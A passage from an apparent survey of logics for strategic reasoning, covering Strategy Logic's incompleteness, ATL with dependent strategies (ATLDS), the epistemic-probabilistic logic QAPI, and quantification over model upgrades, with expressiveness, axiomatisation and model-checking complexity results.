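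5. To express that the number x belongs to the set Y, let the first agent follow x and the fourth follow Y, while the others always choose 0. Then XXp is true exactly if x belongs to Y.

A strategy may respond differently to each first move, so every set of numbers has a strategy that represents it. Quantifying over strategies therefore amounts to quantifying over sets of numbers. Further formulas are true only in models that contain a copy of arithmetic. Deciding whether an SL formula is true in some model is then as hard as deciding the truth of any statement about numbers and sets of numbers. Pshenitsyn concludes that no effective axiom system for SL is complete, even with rules that have infinitely many premises. The AI models GPT 5.6-Sol and GPT 6-Astra generated the main proof after Pshenitsyn asked for a translation from arithmetic.

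This does not conflict with the axioms for FOCL. A variable in FOCL stands for one action, whereas the proof needs a single variable that covers the responses to infinitely many first moves. The proof also needs infinitely many actions, and Pshenitsyn notes that the problem becomes decidable if we limit the number of actions in advance.

### Choosing in a stated order

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) adds only the order of choice to ATL. In the resulting logic, ATLDS, every ability operator has an ordered list P of all the agents. At each step the agents choose in this order, and each sees the choices of those before it. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_P Fφ means that the coalition C can eventually make φ true when the agents choose in the order P.

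Game A is essentially the example Newman and colleagues use. In it, the ATL formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X win is false, but ⟨⟨2⟩⟩₍₁,₂,₃₎X win is true because agent 2 sees agent 1's coin. If all members of C choose before everyone else, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_P means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ in ATL.

With a fixed order, either C can force φ at the next step or the other agents can force ¬φ, because negating a series of quantifiers swaps "there is" and "for all" but leaves the order unchanged. So in matching pennies, only the agent who chooses second can force a win. A coalition never loses abilities if its members see the choices of more outsiders. The order among the members makes no difference, as long as the same outsiders choose before each of them.

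An agent later in the list could know either the present actions of the agents before it or their entire strategies, which also determine what those agents will do later. Newman and colleagues prove that the same ATLDS formulas are true either way. This fits the explanation of why SL[1G] is easier than SL, because each ability claim in ATLDS also has only one goal.

ATLDS is exactly as expressive as SL⁻[SG], the fragment of SL in which a block of quantifiers comes directly before bindings to different variables and a single temporal operator. To translate an ATLDS operator, we go through its list of agents and write ∃ for each member of C and ∀ for each outsider. For example, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩₍₁,₂,₃₎X win becomes ∀x∃y∀z(1,x)(2,y)(3,z)X win. The fragment allows any order of quantifiers, but its formulas cannot share a strategy variable between agents and, unlike the equilibrium formula, cannot combine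 several goals under the same quantifiers.

Newman and colleagues give a complete axiom system for ATLDS. The axioms include superadditivity for coalitions that choose in the same order, the two principles about order, and the recursive equation for "until". Unlike FOCL, ATLDS has long-run operators, so neither temporal operators nor the order of quantifiers alone explains why full SL lacks a complete axiom system.

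Model checking for ATLDS takes polynomial time if the model lists the result of every combination of actions. With compact models it is PSPACE-complete, because a long list of agents can alternate between members and outsiders many times. If the number of agents is fixed, Newman and colleagues place the problem in both NP and co-NP, but polynomial time is enough, since the number of combinations to check at each state is polynomial in the number of actions.

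### Adding knowledge and probability

In SL, it makes no difference whether outsiders follow strategies or act arbitrarily, but it can when information is hidden. Suppose an outsider has to act in two successive states that look the same to it, and a coalition wins if the outsider does the same thing in both. The coalition wins against every memoryless uniform strategy, but can lose if the outsider acts arbitrarily.

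Schnoor's *Quantified Epistemic and Probabilistic ATL* introduces the logic QAPI, which can express both claims. Its basic operator means that if certain coalitions follow certain strategies, using only a specified kind of information, then a temporal condition is true with at least a given probability, whatever the remaining agents do. Other operators express what groups know. QAPI can also express a "winning secure equilibrium", in which two agents both achieve their goals and neither can make the other fail without failing too. Mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma is not secure in this sense.

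The variables in QAPI stand for what Schnoor calls strategy choices, which give each agent a memoryless uniform strategy that depends on the goal and on what the agent knows when it adopts the strategy. Suppose that agent 1 in the junction game can see which way play is going at first but can no longer tell when it has to act. No memoryless uniform strategy works for both directions. With a strategy choice, agent 1 can adopt "always l" or "always r" while it still knows the direction and then keep to it, which requires remembering the decision but not the history.

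QAPI allows quantifiers only at the beginning of a formula. If "there is a strategy choice" could come after "at every next state", the resulting formula would be true at the start of the hidden junction game, even though agent 1 could not tell which strategy to adopt.

One remedy is to require that the agents know that the strategy works. Schnoor argues that the quantifier can then be moved to the beginning, so requiring it to be there loses no generality. This is correct if it must be common knowledge that the strategy works. Schnoor makes the same claim for the weaker requirement that every member knows that the strategy works, but the earlier game in which a dealer shows Alice a colour and Bob a shape is a counterexample. After each deal, Alice and Bob have a pair of strategies that they both know will win, but no single strategy choice works after all four deals.

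Model checking for QAPI is PSPACE-complete when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are probabilistic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard and solvable in triply exponential time. If agents have perfect recall, the problem is undecidable.

### Quantifying over changes to the model

All these logics vary what agents do in a given model. Galimullin and colleagues propose to vary the model as well. Suppose that an upgrade to Anna and Brita's smart contract allows both parties to reject the swap. If φ expresses Anna's ability to ensure the swap once both assets are in, the formula

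[add_reject]¬φ

means that she no longer has it after the upgrade. An operator of this kind describes a change without listing the whole new model, so one can apply the same change to different models.

The next step is to quantify over changes to a system. A designer could then ask whether any permitted upgrade would make the system unsafe, or whether some upgrade would give users an ability they lack. If the permitted upgrades can redirect any transition, the first question becomes trivial, because some upgrade will make almost any system unsafe.

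Galimullin and colleagues present this as a research programme, with only a few logics developed so far. They take much of their inspiration from dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how new information changes what agents know. There, it is hard to predict how such quantifiers will affect a logic's decidability and expressive power. Quantifying over public announcements makes even simple logics undecidable, but quantifying over a broader class of changes, which includes private announcements, leaves the logic decidable and adds no expressive power.

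One can prove that a suitable change exists without constructing one. For public announcements, one can do this by checking every part of the model that might remain after an announcement, without finding a formula to announce. Galimullin and colleagues therefore treat constructing a change as a separate problem, and they would like the result to be short enough for a designer to understand.

The order of quantifiers matters here too. "After every permitted upgrade, Anna has a strategy" allows her to choose a strategy once she knows the new rules. "Anna has a strategy that works after every permitted upgrade" requires one she can choose beforehand, so it cannot rely on any action that only some upgrades provide.
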